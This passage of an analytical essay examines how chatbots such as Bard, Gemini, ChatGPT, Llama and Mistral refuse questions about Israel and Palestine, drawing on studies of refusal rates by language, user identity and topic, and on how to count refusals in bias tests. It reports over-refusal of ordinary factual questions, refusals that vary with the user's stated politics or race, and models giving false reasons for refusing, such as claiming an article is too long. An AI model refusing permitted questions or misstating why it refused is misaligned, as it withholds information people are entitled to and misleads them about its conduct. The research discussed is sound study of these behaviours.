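| Classifier, lower threshold | 147 | 170 | 680 |

The classifier lets 765 people get an answer that the keyword list would have denied them. But 85 of its 220 refusals, nearly 39 per cent, are mistakes. That share rises when requests for a verdict are rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts asked for one, the same classifier would stop 45 of them and 95 other questions, so about two thirds of its refusals would be wrong.

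Lowering the threshold catches 12 more requests for a verdict and turns away 85 more people with ordinary questions. Romano and colleagues call this trade-off inherent, because a company can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A company that fears bad publicity will probably choose the lower threshold, because any of the 15 verdicts the original classifier lets through could be shared as a screenshot, while most people who get a needless refusal will just search elsewhere.

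The mistakes would also fall unevenly across subjects. Dai and colleagues put 3,121 Wikipedia articles through OpenAI's classifier. It flagged only 2.4 per cent of them, but 81.5 per cent of those were flagged for violence. They included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and an account of human rights violations in Turkmenistan. Encyclopedia articles are not users' questions, and OpenAI did not design this classifier to block a topic. Even so, it is hard to ask about the 7 October attack or the death toll in Gaza without mentioning killing. A filter with this weakness would probably stop more factual questions about the war than about anything else in the region, and people often need current answers to those questions.

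### Different rules in different languages

A keyword list covers only the languages it was written in. The English word "Palestine" does not match the German "Palästina", for example. Classifiers and refusal training depend on examples, which are scarcer in some languages than in others. A company can therefore end up with a stricter rule in one language than in another without planning to.

Romano and colleagues found that Copilot's block on questions about the 2024 European elections stopped 90 per cent of their prompts in English, 80 per cent in Polish and 72 per cent in French, but only 28 per cent in German. The rate could also change when they asked equivalent questions about the American election in the same language.

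Chatbots sometimes refuse more often in other languages than in English. In November 2023, Bard began answering questions in English about who was to blame for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Around 21 November, it still sent users who asked this in French, German or Dutch to Google Search, according to International Policy Digest. Google may have been reopening the topic one language at a time. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that every model tested, including those from outside China, refused political questions more often in Chinese than in English.

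Bard's refusals in Russian protected Putin's government. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard handled questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin and his government, the Russian opposition, and politicians from Ukraine and the United States. In Russian, Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin, even when Google Search had the information. Leaked data from the Russian search company Yandex indicated that the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines, and Bard's refusals generally matched them. This does not prove that Google followed the guidelines, because caution about a sensitive subject could produce the same refusals and leave a Russian reader without the same information.

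The languages that matter most for Israel and Palestine are Arabic, Hebrew and English. In the study of political figures, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the French model Mistral all refused most often in Arabic. That study was not about the conflict, but it suggests that a chatbot could refuse a question in Arabic that it would answer in English. A paired-prompt test only in English would miss this.

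### Why the chatbot's explanation is poor evidence

Bard told the writer for International Policy Digest that it was "a text-based AI" and could not assist. That was true, but it did not explain the refusal, since Bard answered questions about Ukraine. Its other explanation, that it lacked the capacity to understand, is hard to reconcile with the detailed information it gave CyberGuy about the Irish Republican Army and ISIS.

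These replies may have nothing to do with the cause of the refusal. If the text is canned, an employee wrote it and may have chosen a vague excuse on purpose. If the model generated it, the model produced words that plausibly follow a refusal. A model has no record of the filters around it or the training decisions behind its behaviour unless the developer has put that information in its instructions.

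Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Of these refusals, 70 per cent called the request harmful, illegal or wrong, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the developer's rules and 1 per cent claimed that the model was unable to help. The researchers do not count a phrase such as "As an AI" as a reason, so Bard's "text-based AI" reply is a refusal without a reason, while Bard's claim about capacity belongs to the 1 per cent category. The shares would be different for questions about this conflict, since many of the prompts concerned crimes, where an ethical objection may well be accurate. The study was not designed to check whether the stated reasons were true.

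Dai and colleagues checked some of the reasons given for refusals and found evidence against several. In about 70 per cent of its refusals, GPT-4.1 said that the article was too long to repeat. It gave this reason for "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", one of the longest articles in the collection, but in more than 380 cases it had repeated a longer one. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence permits copying with attribution. In others, the model said it could not verify events after its training ended, although it repeated other articles about equally recent events. The researchers therefore treat such explanations as language the models have learned to use when refusing, not as accounts of the cause.

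Bard's account of its own block also changed. When the writer for International Policy Digest asked why it no longer blamed either side, Bard replied that it had recently updated its responses to be more neutral. Offered a right of reply to the article, it cited a "technical issue" and said it could now answer in all languages, although he had recorded refusals in French, German and Dutch. Google had already told reporters that it had switched the answers off itself. A company's statement may be incomplete or self-serving, but someone who knows the cause can write it.

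### Limits that companies do not announce

Google's statement, as CyberGuy quotes it, described the block as covering "associated queries" without listing any subjects, words or languages. Someone asking about Palestine, Texas, could not have learned from the statement that the block applied to their question.

Google's announcements about its limits on election questions were also incomplete. Urman and Makhortykh later evaluated Gemini and found that it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed. The extra refusals could come from a deliberate rule that Google did not disclose, or from a filter that blocked more than its designers intended. A user who gets a refusal can't tell which, even from Google's announcements.

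Repeated testing can show that a model's refusals have changed, but not why. Dai and colleagues' AI Watchman system gives several models the same articles about every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic they call "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 per cent, though OpenAI had announced no change. Neither GPT-5, which was then new, nor OpenAI's separate classifier showed a similar rise. The researchers suggest that OpenAI might have been responding to outside pressure or trying out a policy on one model.

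The rise may also be random variation. Each topic in the collection covers at most ten articles, so the rise amounts to four articles or fewer, and GPT-4.1's refusals fluctuated more than those of any other model in the study. When refusals of articles about abortion rose that September, the researchers ran some of the prompts 100 times before concluding that the increase was probably real. The Israel result would need the same repeated testing before anyone could call it a change of policy.

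## What tests have found about refusals on this conflict

In one of the first comparisons, early in the war, the GDELT Project asked four chatbots two questions about the conflict, too few to estimate a refusal rate. Researchers have since run larger tests, some of which varied the names in the prompt or the description of the person asking.

### Prompts with and without the names

In *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, Attia (2026) tested whether Gemini and ChatGPT refuse more often when a prompt names the parties. Attia, who teaches media studies in Egypt, wrote 13 prompts, each asking for a three-line caption. One asked for a caption saying that children in Palestine were starving because of Israeli restrictions. Others were about women without sanitary products in Gaza, civilians burned to death in an Israeli strike on Rafah, and bias in the Western media. A second version of each prompt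 removed or replaced words such as "Israel", "Palestine" and "Gaza".

Between May and July 2024, Attia typed both versions into the two chatbots' websites, with default settings and a fresh session each time. Each chatbot received each version once, for 52 replies in all.

| Chatbot | Refused with the names, of 13 | Refused without the names, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7 (54%) | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 4 (31%) | 1 (8%) |

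Gemini treated the two versions differently in seven pairs, each time refusing the one with the names. If the names made no difference, all seven would go in the same direction only about one time in 64. ChatGPT had three such pairs, also all in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in four. The test is therefore fairly good evidence about Gemini but weak evidence about ChatGPT.

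These figures come from the article's tables, which its text contradicts. According to the text, Gemini refused all 13 prompts with the names, but the table records six of them as answered. The text also states that ChatGPT refused only the prompt about rape. It attributes one of Gemini's refusals to the words "Palestine" and "Israeli", although the printed prompt contains neither. In both the tables and the text, Gemini refused more often than ChatGPT, and more often with the names than without them.

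The contradiction between the text and the table matters more for working out how Gemini's block operated. Twelve of the 13 prompts contained "Israel", "Israeli" or "Palestine", so a keyword list would have stopped nearly all of them, which matches the text. The table fits a classifier or refusal training better. According to the table, Gemini wrote the caption about people burned to death in Rafah but refused the one about sanitary products, so the severity of the subject does not explain which prompts it refused.

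Removing the names also removed an accusation, because a caption saying that Israeli soldiers have raped women in Gaza accuses identifiable people of a crime and a general caption about sexual violence does not. A rule against unproven accusations could therefore produce some of the same refusals, even if Google had no rule about Israel and Palestine. Attia accepts this explanation for several of the refusals, but elsewhere the article attributes them to a bias against Palestinians in Gemini's training data.

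Accusations explain some refusals better than others. The table lists three of Gemini's seven refusals as safety-related, including those for the prompts about rape and starvation, and the other four as generic. Attia takes the generic refusals as a sign of sensitivity to the conflict itself. One of them was for a prompt requesting a caption that said children in Gaza do not get the childhood that children in Tel Aviv have. Attia calls this prompt "fully neutral", but it also described Tel Aviv as part of "the stolen land", which may have triggered the refusal.

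No prompt argued the Israeli side, so the study can't show whether Gemini treated Palestinians worse than Israelis. Showing that would take matching prompts, such as a request for a caption about the Israeli children whom Hamas held hostage. Prompts accusing the Russian army of similar acts would also help show whether Gemini was cautious about this conflict or about any named army. Egyptian Streets' comparison with Russia used only one pair of prompts.

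Attia asked for partisan captions rather than information, so Gemini's refusal rate of 54 per cent is weak evidence of how often it refused people who wanted information. Gizmodo's rate of one half has a similar limitation because its prompts were chosen to be controversial. The main advantage of Attia's study is that it used the websites ordinary people use, whereas most of the larger tests since then have used an API, which may bypass an app's filters.

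### This conflict compared with other subjects

Attia asked only about this conflict, so the study can't show whether chatbots refuse it more than other subjects. In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an audit of 34,400 responses from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It found more refusals on Israel than on other topics. The ADL was looking for bias against Jews and Israel, and it also objected to the refusals on moral grounds, which the next section describes.

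Google and Meta disputed the audit. Google said the ADL had tested a developer version of Gemini, not the one consumers use. Meta said people usually ask its AI open-ended questions rather than make it choose from a list of prepared answers.

Google's objection is reasonable if the question is how the public version of Gemini responds, but it does less to discredit the finding about refusals. If Google left its safeguards on Israel out of the API, as it had with elections, an audit of the developer version would have undercounted refusals. Meta's objection is harder to dismiss, because later evidence shows that the form of a question can greatly affect whether a model answers.

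Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came across a different kind of failure in *ConsistencyAI* while testing whether models give different facts to different people. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 subjects, including the causes of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They asked each question 100 times, each time describing the person asking as a different invented American.

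Of the 37,500 queries, 95 produced an error or no response. The researchers first suspected their own software, so they rebuilt it to send the prompts in batches and retry each failed query up to five times. The failures continued, and 67 of the 95 concerned this conflict. All 67 came from two models made by the French company Mistral, with 48 from Mistral-medium-3.1 and 19 from Mistral-saba.

The 95 failures were only about a quarter of 1 per cent of all queries, but two models failed often on this conflict. Mistral-medium-3.1 failed on 48 of its 100 queries about it, and Mistral-saba on 19 of 100. On the other 14 subjects combined, with 100 queries per model on each, Mistral-medium-3.1 failed four times and Mistral-saba never did. The remaining 23 models, including a third from Mistral, had no failures on this conflict.

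Random technical faults would be unlikely to cluster around one subject like this. Noels and colleagues treated error messages as a sign of a filter outside the model, and such a filter may be the cause here too. However, Banyas and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many companies' models, so they could not see where a query failed. They write that the pattern could suggest that developers had made the models avoid controversial subjects, but that confirming this would need further study.

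The 95 failures also exclude explicit refusals. Claude 3.5 said 58 times that it was uncomfortable giving facts on a subject, mostly when the invented user was a child. The paper does not break those replies down by subject, so they can't be added to the count for this conflict.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent comparison across subjects. The researchers took questions on ten political subjects from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and asked the model to answer on a five-point scale. In one example, the user is a liberal Black man in his 40s with a secondary education, and the question is whether the model favours American military assistance to Israel. The biographies covered every combination of politics, race, gender, age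 and education, which gave 2,700 users and more than 300,000 prompts per model.

Llama 3.1 8B, an older and fairly small model from Meta, refused 59 per cent of the prompts about Gaza on the first attempt. This was its highest rate for any subject, compared with 30 per cent overall. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, refused only 4.5 per cent of the prompts about Gaza, although it refused 18 per cent of all prompts and 72 per cent of those about abortion.

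Abortion was also the most refused subject for Llama 4 Scout (23 per cent), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (30 per cent) and GPT-6 Luna (17 per cent). The other models with enough data, including ones from DeepSeek and Mistral, refused less than 1 per cent of prompts overall. Only one model, an old one, refused prompts about Gaza more often than those on any other subject. The ADL's finding from early 2025 may no longer describe the models companies now offer, although an opinion survey run through an API can't show how their apps behave.

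The survey questions behind the 59 per cent asked for opinions, which a developer could reasonably want a model to withhold. The figure also does not mean that Llama would refuse a factual question, such as where Gaza is. In other parts of the study, the researchers left out the biographies and asked models to agree or disagree with a statement, or to answer a question in up to 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable replies to all of those prompts, including the ones about Gaza. But it gave a usable rating for only 70 per cent of the original survey questions when they came without a biography.

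Meta was therefore right that the form of a question matters. However, Llama readily chose from prepared answers when the prompt gave it a statement to judge, so having to choose does not seem to have been the obstacle. Survey questions often ask "do you favour or oppose", and a model that has learned to say it holds no opinions may refuse because of the word "you". The study did not test that explanation.

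### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also used the biographies to check whether models refuse some users more than others when they ask the same question, and found that several did. The table gives the share of prompts refused on the first attempt, broken down by the politics stated in the biography.

| Model and prompts | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
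|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gaza only | 64.9% | not given | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all subjects | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, all subjects | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, all subjects | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but they differed in how they treated neutral users. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so its pattern looks more like leniency towards liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more likely to refuse users who stated any political position, especially a conservative one. Its figures cover all ten subjects, and abortion accounts for many of its refusals, so they don't show how it handles Gaza in particular.

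Refusal rates also varied by race, though less consistently. Llama 3.1 8B refused 72 per cent of the Gaza prompts from users whose biography called them Indigenous, compared with 59 per cent from White users. Its successor, Llama 4 Scout, refused White users most across all subjects, at 11.9 per cent, with Indigenous users just behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused White users most, at 22 per cent. A deliberate policy towards any group would probably produce differences that varied less from one model to the next.

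For this conflict, the most important comparison would be between Arab and Jewish users. Both were among the ten groups in the study, but the table of Llama's refusals by subject lists only five groups and includes neither. Across all subjects, Llama 3.1 8B refused each group between 25 and 31 per cent of the time, so their refusal rates differed by at most about six points. The difference on Gaza could be larger or smaller.

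These results complicate the argument that refusing treats everyone alike. A keyword list does treat people alike if they type the same words, because it reacts to "Gaza" whoever the user is. But a model trained to refuse processes the description of the user together with the question, and when the question is close to the edge of what the model has learned to refuse, that description can determine whether it answers. If a conservative and a liberal asked Llama 3.1 8B the same question about Gaza, the conservative would be about 15 percentage points more likely to get a refusal.

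Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used the biographies as a stand-in for what chatbots can learn about users from passing remarks and, in some cases, from details kept from earlier conversations. Few people introduce themselves with their race, age and education before asking a question, and the study did not test long conversations or a chatbot's memory of a real user. It also did not identify what in the models' training caused the differences. A company that says it refuses everyone equally would still need to test that claim with different users, because comparing only questions about Israelis with questions about Palestinians would not detect these differences.

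Whether a model refused also depended partly on chance. The researchers resubmitted each refused or unusable prompt up to five times. Llama 3.1 8B refused 30 per cent of prompts the first time, but after the retries it had given a usable rating for 83 per cent of them. A user who was refused could therefore often have got an answer by asking again, which puts people who take the first refusal as final at a disadvantage.

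### Refusing only one side

Whether a model refuses can also depend on which side a prompt accuses. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poli-Bias*. They wrote scenarios in which one country commits an international crime against another, then swapped the two countries and kept everything else the same, including the year and the invented place names. They asked each model to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target. A model that applied the same standards to both countries should have given much the same analysis both times.

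One study tested seven downloadable models on 5,600 pairs of prompts covering 32 pairs of countries, including Israel–Palestine and Iran–Israel. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two replies in each pair and scored how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

Israel and Palestine had an average unevenness score of 4.85, the third highest after China and Taiwan (5.33) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24). Iran and Israel came fourth, at 4.56. Ethiopia and Eritrea, which have also been in conflict, had one of the lowest scores among the disputed pairs, at 2.89. A score of zero would be unrealistic, because two long replies always differ somewhat, and the models gave uneven replies even about fictional countries. But every model's replies were more uneven for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones.

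Some of the unevenness came from refusals. Abboud and colleagues counted it as unequal treatment when a model refused the task for one country and performed it for the other. They also counted cases where a model rejected the premise for only one country, for example by telling the user that the events described were false. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3 per cent of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B in 14.2 per cent. No other model exceeded 2.8 per cent.

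Those percentages combine 16 pairs of countries, and the paper gives no separate figure for Israel and Palestine. Both Qwen models were much more uneven in scenarios involving China than in the others, so China may account for a large part of their one-sided replies. The study shows that some models reject a scenario for one country and accept it for another, and that replies about Israel and Palestine are more uneven than most. It doesn't show how much of that unevenness comes from one-sided refusals.

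OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.87 for countries in conflict or tension, the lowest and nominally best score. Abboud and colleagues say this partly reflects how consistently the model refused. It often refused both versions of a scenario, and only 3.8 per cent of its pairs contained a one-sided refusal. Under their rules, a model that refused every prompt in the same way would score a perfect zero, although it would be useless to anyone who wanted an analysis.

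### How to count a refusal

Every study of bias has to decide how to treat questions a chatbot did not answer, and the decision can change the result. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions about Israelis and the same 100 about Palestinians. A rater scores each answer 1 if it is fair and 0 if it is unfair. The bias score is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in percentage points.

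Chatbot A refuses 10 of 100 questions about Israelis and 60 of 100 about Palestinians. Of the answers it gives, 70 per cent are fair for each group (63 of 90 for Israelis and 28 of 40 for Palestinians), so it appears unbiased if the tester drops the refusals. If each refusal counts as neutral and gets half a point, the scores are 68 for Israelis and 58 for Palestinians, a gap of 10. If refusals count as failures and get no points, the scores are 63 and 28, a gap of 35.

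Chatbot B refuses half the questions in each group, but 40 of its 50 answers about Israelis are fair, compared with only 20 of its 50 answers about Palestinians. Chatbot C refuses every question.

| Chatbot (invented figures) | Refusals: Israelis, Palestinians | Gap if refusals are dropped | Gap if counted as neutral | Gap if counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 60 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
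| B | 50, 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 100, 100 | no score | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the refusals makes A look perfectly fair and B look the worst. Counting them as failures makes A look the worst. Neither method is wrong, because the first measures whether the answers given were fair and the second measures how likely a person was to get a fair answer at all. Counting a refusal as neutral assumes that refusing is neutral, which people dispute.

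None of the three methods catches Chatbot C, so testers need to publish the refusal rate for each group next to the bias score.

Whether refusals are counted has affected test results to different degrees. When Abboud and colleagues left out pairs with a refusal, Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness score for countries in conflict or tension fell from 4.96 to 3.56. When they also left out pairs in which it rejected the premise, the score fell to 3.27, about a third below the original. The remaining unevenness was in the model's analysis itself.

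The choice of how to treat missing ratings mattered less for Claude Haiku 5.5 in the biography study. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how far its ratings differed between liberal and conservative users. The gap was 0.62 points on the five-point scale when they dropped the missing ratings and 0.55 when they counted them as neutral. They also calculated that the gap could have ranged from slightly below zero to 1.15 points if the missing ratings had all gone one way or all the other. Such extremes are unlikely, but they show how far the true gap could be from the measured one at this refusal rate.

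Failed replies may also have produced one of the main findings of *ConsistencyAI*. Banyas and colleagues scored how similar in meaning each model's replies were to one another, with 1 meaning identical, and reported that models differed more on this conflict than on any other subject. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.92. But the two lowest belonged to the two Mistral models with the errors, and the paper notes that several replies from the lowest scorer were empty or invalid. Without those two models, the range is 0.73 to 0.92, narrower than the range for American housing costs.

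Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused only 5.4 per cent of the biography prompts on the first attempt, far fewer than Claude Haiku 5.5. But even after the retries, it gave a usable rating for only 59 per cent of them, compared with 88 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of Gemini's missing ratings were overviews of the issue without a number, and they were more common when the user was conservative. Gemini was therefore more willing to answer than Claude if only outright refusals count, but much less willing if every missing rating counts. However, many people who ask about the war might prefer an overview to a number from one to five.

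## Why one side reads refusal as erasure and the other as evasion

A chatbot that refuses to answer makes no claim about the conflict, so people tend to interpret the refusal based on how other institutions have treated them. Many Palestinians and their supporters have seen maps without their country's name and had posts taken down by social media companies, so they see a chatbot's refusal to say where Palestine is as much the same kind of erasure. Many Israelis and their supporters remember how slowly some institutions condemned the attack of 7 October 2023. When a chatbot won't say what Hamas is, it seems to them to be evading the subject as those institutions did.

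Israelis and Palestinians also disagree among themselves. Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president and a rival of Hamas, condemned the killing and abduction of civilians on 7 October in a letter to the French president in June 2025. A month later, the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. A chatbot that refuses to discuss either subject leaves out something that people on both sides have said. Many of the chatbots' most vocal critics are neither Israeli nor Palestinian. The Media Research Center and the ADL are American, and Egyptian Streets is an Egyptian magazine.

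### A country that some people say does not exist

In early 2024 Gemini told users where Israel was but sent them to Google Search when they asked about Palestine. A Portuguese user who got no answer to "where is Portugal?" would probably assume that the software had broken. A Palestinian has reasons to suspect that the chatbot is taking a side, because people still argue about whether Palestine exists. In March 2023 Bezalel Smotrich, Israel's finance minister, said in a speech in Paris that there was no such thing as a Palestinian people. More than 150 of the United Nations' 193 member states recognise a Palestinian state, but Israel and the United States do not.

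Palestinians had made similar complaints about Google's maps for years. In August 2016 a Palestinian journalists' association accused Google of deleting Palestine from Google Maps, and hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition asking Google to include the name. Google replied that the map had never carried the label "Palestine", so the name had not been deleted, but that a bug had removed the labels for the West Bank and the Gaza Strip. In 2018 the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh complained that Google Maps showed some Palestinian villages that Israel does not recognise only when users zoomed in very close.

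Google has also drawn complaints for using the name. In 2013 it changed the title of its local homepage from "Palestinian Territories" to "Palestine", and critics took this as recognition of a Palestinian state, according to Fox News. A company with that history might well decide it is safest to avoid the word, but the other side objects when it does.

Complaints about social media are more common. *Hashtag Palestine 2025*, 7amleh's annual report (Qadi, 2026), counts 538 cases of alleged censorship reported to the group that year, including 167 removed posts and 158 suspended accounts. In the same year, YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights organisations, removing more than 700 videos. The report also cites leaked data, published by Drop Site News, according to which Meta complied with 94 per cent of Israeli government requests to take down posts after 7 October,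 removing more than 90,000.

The 538 cases show why a Palestinian user might not treat a chatbot's refusal as an isolated fault, but they come from people who sought out an advocacy group, so they don't measure how often platforms remove Palestinian posts compared with Israeli ones. A removed post is still a greater loss than a refused question. The platform has taken away something a person made, and a video documenting a killing may exist nowhere else, while someone Gemini refuses can still look up basic facts about Gaza elsewhere.

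### What counts as erasure

Researchers on language models use "erasure" to name a type of harm, but they define it differently. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) uses the word only when a system describes a group in terms that belong to another, usually dominant, group. It classes failing to represent a group at all as a separate form of omission, which treats the group as invisible or nonexistent. Refusing to locate Palestine fits the second description better.

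The most detailed definition comes from Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*. They call something erasure when a system's output gives less weight to a person, place or idea than a better output would have done, and when this repeats a pattern that ought not to be repeated. Anyone making the accusation has to specify six things, which is easy to do for Gemini's reply about Palestine:

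| What the accuser must specify | "Where is Palestine?", Gemini, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who or what the system erases | Palestine, as a place and a national identity |
| Where the erasure appears | Gemini's reply |
| What the output should reflect | Ordinary geography, which Gemini gave for Israel |
| The harmful pattern it repeats | Denials that Palestine or a Palestinian people exists |
| A better output | A sentence locating the West Bank and Gaza, perhaps with a note on recognition |
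| What is missing by comparison | The location |

The definition makes the complaint precise enough to dispute, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the fourth row requires a moral judgement. Somebody who thinks Palestinians have suffered no such pattern of denial would fill in that row differently, and Liu and colleagues accept that the comparison depends on values. The definition also fits Bard's refusal in October 2023 to say where Israel is. HarperCollins left Israel off an atlas it sold to schools in the Gulf, then withdrew and pulped the book after the British press discovered the omission in 2014.

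Chatbots can also erase Palestinians when they do answer. *The political economy of AI* (King, Abbas and Jegić, 2026), a study in Third World Quarterly, compared ChatGPT's answers about Palestinians in English and Arabic and found biased wording and missing context in both languages. ChatGPT left out Palestinians' human rights, refugee status and right of return, which is the claim of those who fled or were expelled in 1948, and of their descendants, to go back to homes in what is now Israel. The study also accuses ChatGPT of reproducing denial of the Nakba (Arabic for "catastrophe"), the Palestinian name for that displacement.

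Whether an omission matters depends on the question. An answer about the origin of the refugee camps in Lebanon is seriously incomplete without 1948, but an answer about the population of Ramallah is not. King and colleagues also begin from a theory of "digital Orientalism" and describe the war as a genocide, so a sceptic could ask how much the theory influenced what they counted as bias. Alali and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested favoured the Palestinian side. Both results can be true, because a model may pick the Palestinian side when a prompt asks it to choose and still leave Palestinian history out of an ordinary answer.

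*Shaping Media Narratives on the Palestinian Issue*, published in a Palestinian university's journal, reported more mixed results. It compared news text from four models, including Jais, which was built for Arabic. Its preliminary findings are that such tools can widen the range of accounts of the conflict or reinforce existing biases, depending on a model's training data and origin. It encourages journalists to use models that present facts neutrally, while King and colleagues want readers to learn to recognise the bias; neither recommendation supports refusing to answer.

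### Condemning Russia but not Israel

In August 2024, Egyptian Streets asked ChatGPT and Gemini to write an article condemning Russia's policies in Ukraine, and then one condemning Israel's war on Gaza. Both chatbots condemned Russia, and ChatGPT wrote that its policies "must be unequivocally condemned". For the article on Israel, Gemini refused, while ChatGPT called the conflict "contentious and polarizing" and attributed any criticism to "critics of Israel's policies".

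This comparison is in one respect harder to answer than the complaint about geography. Both chatbots had just condemned one government, so a developer would need a reason for treating the other differently. A developer can reasonably hold that a chatbot should not condemn governments, but that principle would rule out both condemnations. The user had also asked for an article, and a chatbot can write a persuasive article without presenting the argument as its own view.

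The UN General Assembly deplored Russia's invasion by 141 votes to five in March 2022, while Israel's campaign followed an attack on its own territory and divided Western governments much more. A model trained on English-language news will probably reflect that. This explains the difference in its answers without entirely justifying it, since a chatbot that matches the views of Western governments is not neutral to someone in Cairo. The magazine tried only a few prompts and didn't ask for an article condemning Hamas. A ready condemnation would have made the charge of bias much stronger, while hedging would have made caution about this conflict the likely cause.

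ChatGPT's answer to the magazine's other question, whether the war was a genocide, had a plainer fault. It called the matter "deeply contentious and sensitive" and did not mention South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). People dispute the genocide label but not that the case exists, so ChatGPT could have reported the case without taking a side.

Huquq's *The Algorithmic Erasure of Atrocity* claims that chatbots which avoid questions about Gaza, or about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, undermine the right to truth, a principle of human rights law that entitles victims and societies to know the facts about serious abuses. That right mainly places duties on states, so it is a stretch to say a chatbot violates it. The practical worry is more convincing. If people increasingly learn about wars from chatbots, what chatbots leave out will be less widely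 known.

Huquq's main example is weaker. Grok had stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, citing the ICJ among its sources. After X suspended and restored its account, Grok wrote that the court had found a "plausible" risk of genocide but that intent was unproven. Huquq treats this change as political pressure diluting the truth, but the court had not ruled that Israel was committing genocide, so the later, more hedged answer was more accurate on that point.

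### Whether a lack of intent answers the complaint

The best reply to the charge of erasure is that a crude filter can produce these refusals without anybody wanting to hide Palestine. Attia points out that a refusal by moderation software need not express a political position. Bard's behavior in October 2023 supports this, because it also refused questions about Israel, which a company trying to hide only Palestine would not have blocked.

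This is a good answer to people who say that Google meant to erase Palestine, since nothing public shows that it did, but not to people who object to the result. Liu and colleagues quote one definition of erasure as a lack of adequate representation "whether intentional or not", and another that includes obscuring an identity by accident. They also cite research showing that blocklists meant to stop harmful speech can stop all discussion of race. Mona Shtaya of 7amleh made a similar point about training data to Doha News, arguing that biased data will make the product biased against Palestinians. The outlet added that this holds whether or not the bias is conscious.

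Social media offers a precedent. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to review its conduct during the fighting of May 2021. BSR's 2022 report found no intentional bias, but found unintentional bias that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so it removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. The technical cause made no difference to a Palestinian whose post was removed, but it did change the remedy, because Meta needed to build better software more than it needed to discipline anyone.

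The YouTube deletions are a different case. YouTube deliberately removed the three channels, and confirmed that it did so to comply with American sanctions on the organisations, which had cooperated with the International Criminal Court. The videos are gone from the site whatever its motive, but the motive matters to anyone deciding whether to blame YouTube or the US government.

Lack of intent also becomes a weaker excuse with time. 404 Media published its comparison of Israel and Palestine in early 2024 and asked Google about it. That August, Egyptian Streets wrote that Gemini would not answer any prompt about Israel or Palestine. The magazine probably meant any prompt it had tried, since Gemini had written several captions for Attia in the preceding months. Google may never have wanted Gemini to withhold information about Palestinians, but by August it had had months to learn that this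 was happening and decide whether to accept it.

### Silence about a massacre

The charge of evasion also depends on how people had seen institutions respond to the attack. UN Women, the UN agency for women's rights, took nearly eight weeks to condemn Hamas's attack by name, and Israeli women's groups accused it of ignoring Israeli victims. Many Jewish organisations made similar complaints about universities. Bard's refusals became public in the first weeks of this argument. If someone asks a neighbour about a massacre and the neighbour changes the subject, it is natural to suspect that the neighbour doesn't want to condemn it.

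When Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center asked Bard whether Hamas was a terrorist organisation, it replied that it was "just a language model" and could not help. Fox News began its report by saying that the United States and many of its allies call Hamas a terrorist group but that Bard was "unable to come to the same conclusion". Bard had given no conclusion, but Fox News treated its refusal to answer as a failure to agree, as did many Israelis and their supporters.

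Bard had also named the capitals of Israel's neighbours but not Israel's, and had described ISIS in detail. A user who saw only those replies could reasonably conclude that Google was more nervous about describing Hamas than other armed groups, and treated Israel as less of a normal country than Syria.

The best reply to this charge is again that the filter was crude. Bard also refused to answer questions about Palestine, which Schneider's published questions did not test, so its refusals did not reflect sympathy for Hamas at Google. That explanation doesn't help an Israeli whose relatives were murdered and who finds that a product from one of the world's largest companies won't say who murdered them.

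The ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, made a broader charge in the organisation's audit, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025). He warned that models which "refuse to acknowledge certain truths" can distort public debate and contribute to antisemitism. The charge is strongest for conspiracy theories. The ADL asked models how far they agreed with statements including some about the "great replacement", a racist theory which in one version accuses Jews of organising mass immigration. If a user asks whether that is true and the chatbot declines to discuss it, the user may conclude that the theory is merely controversial, when in fact it is false.

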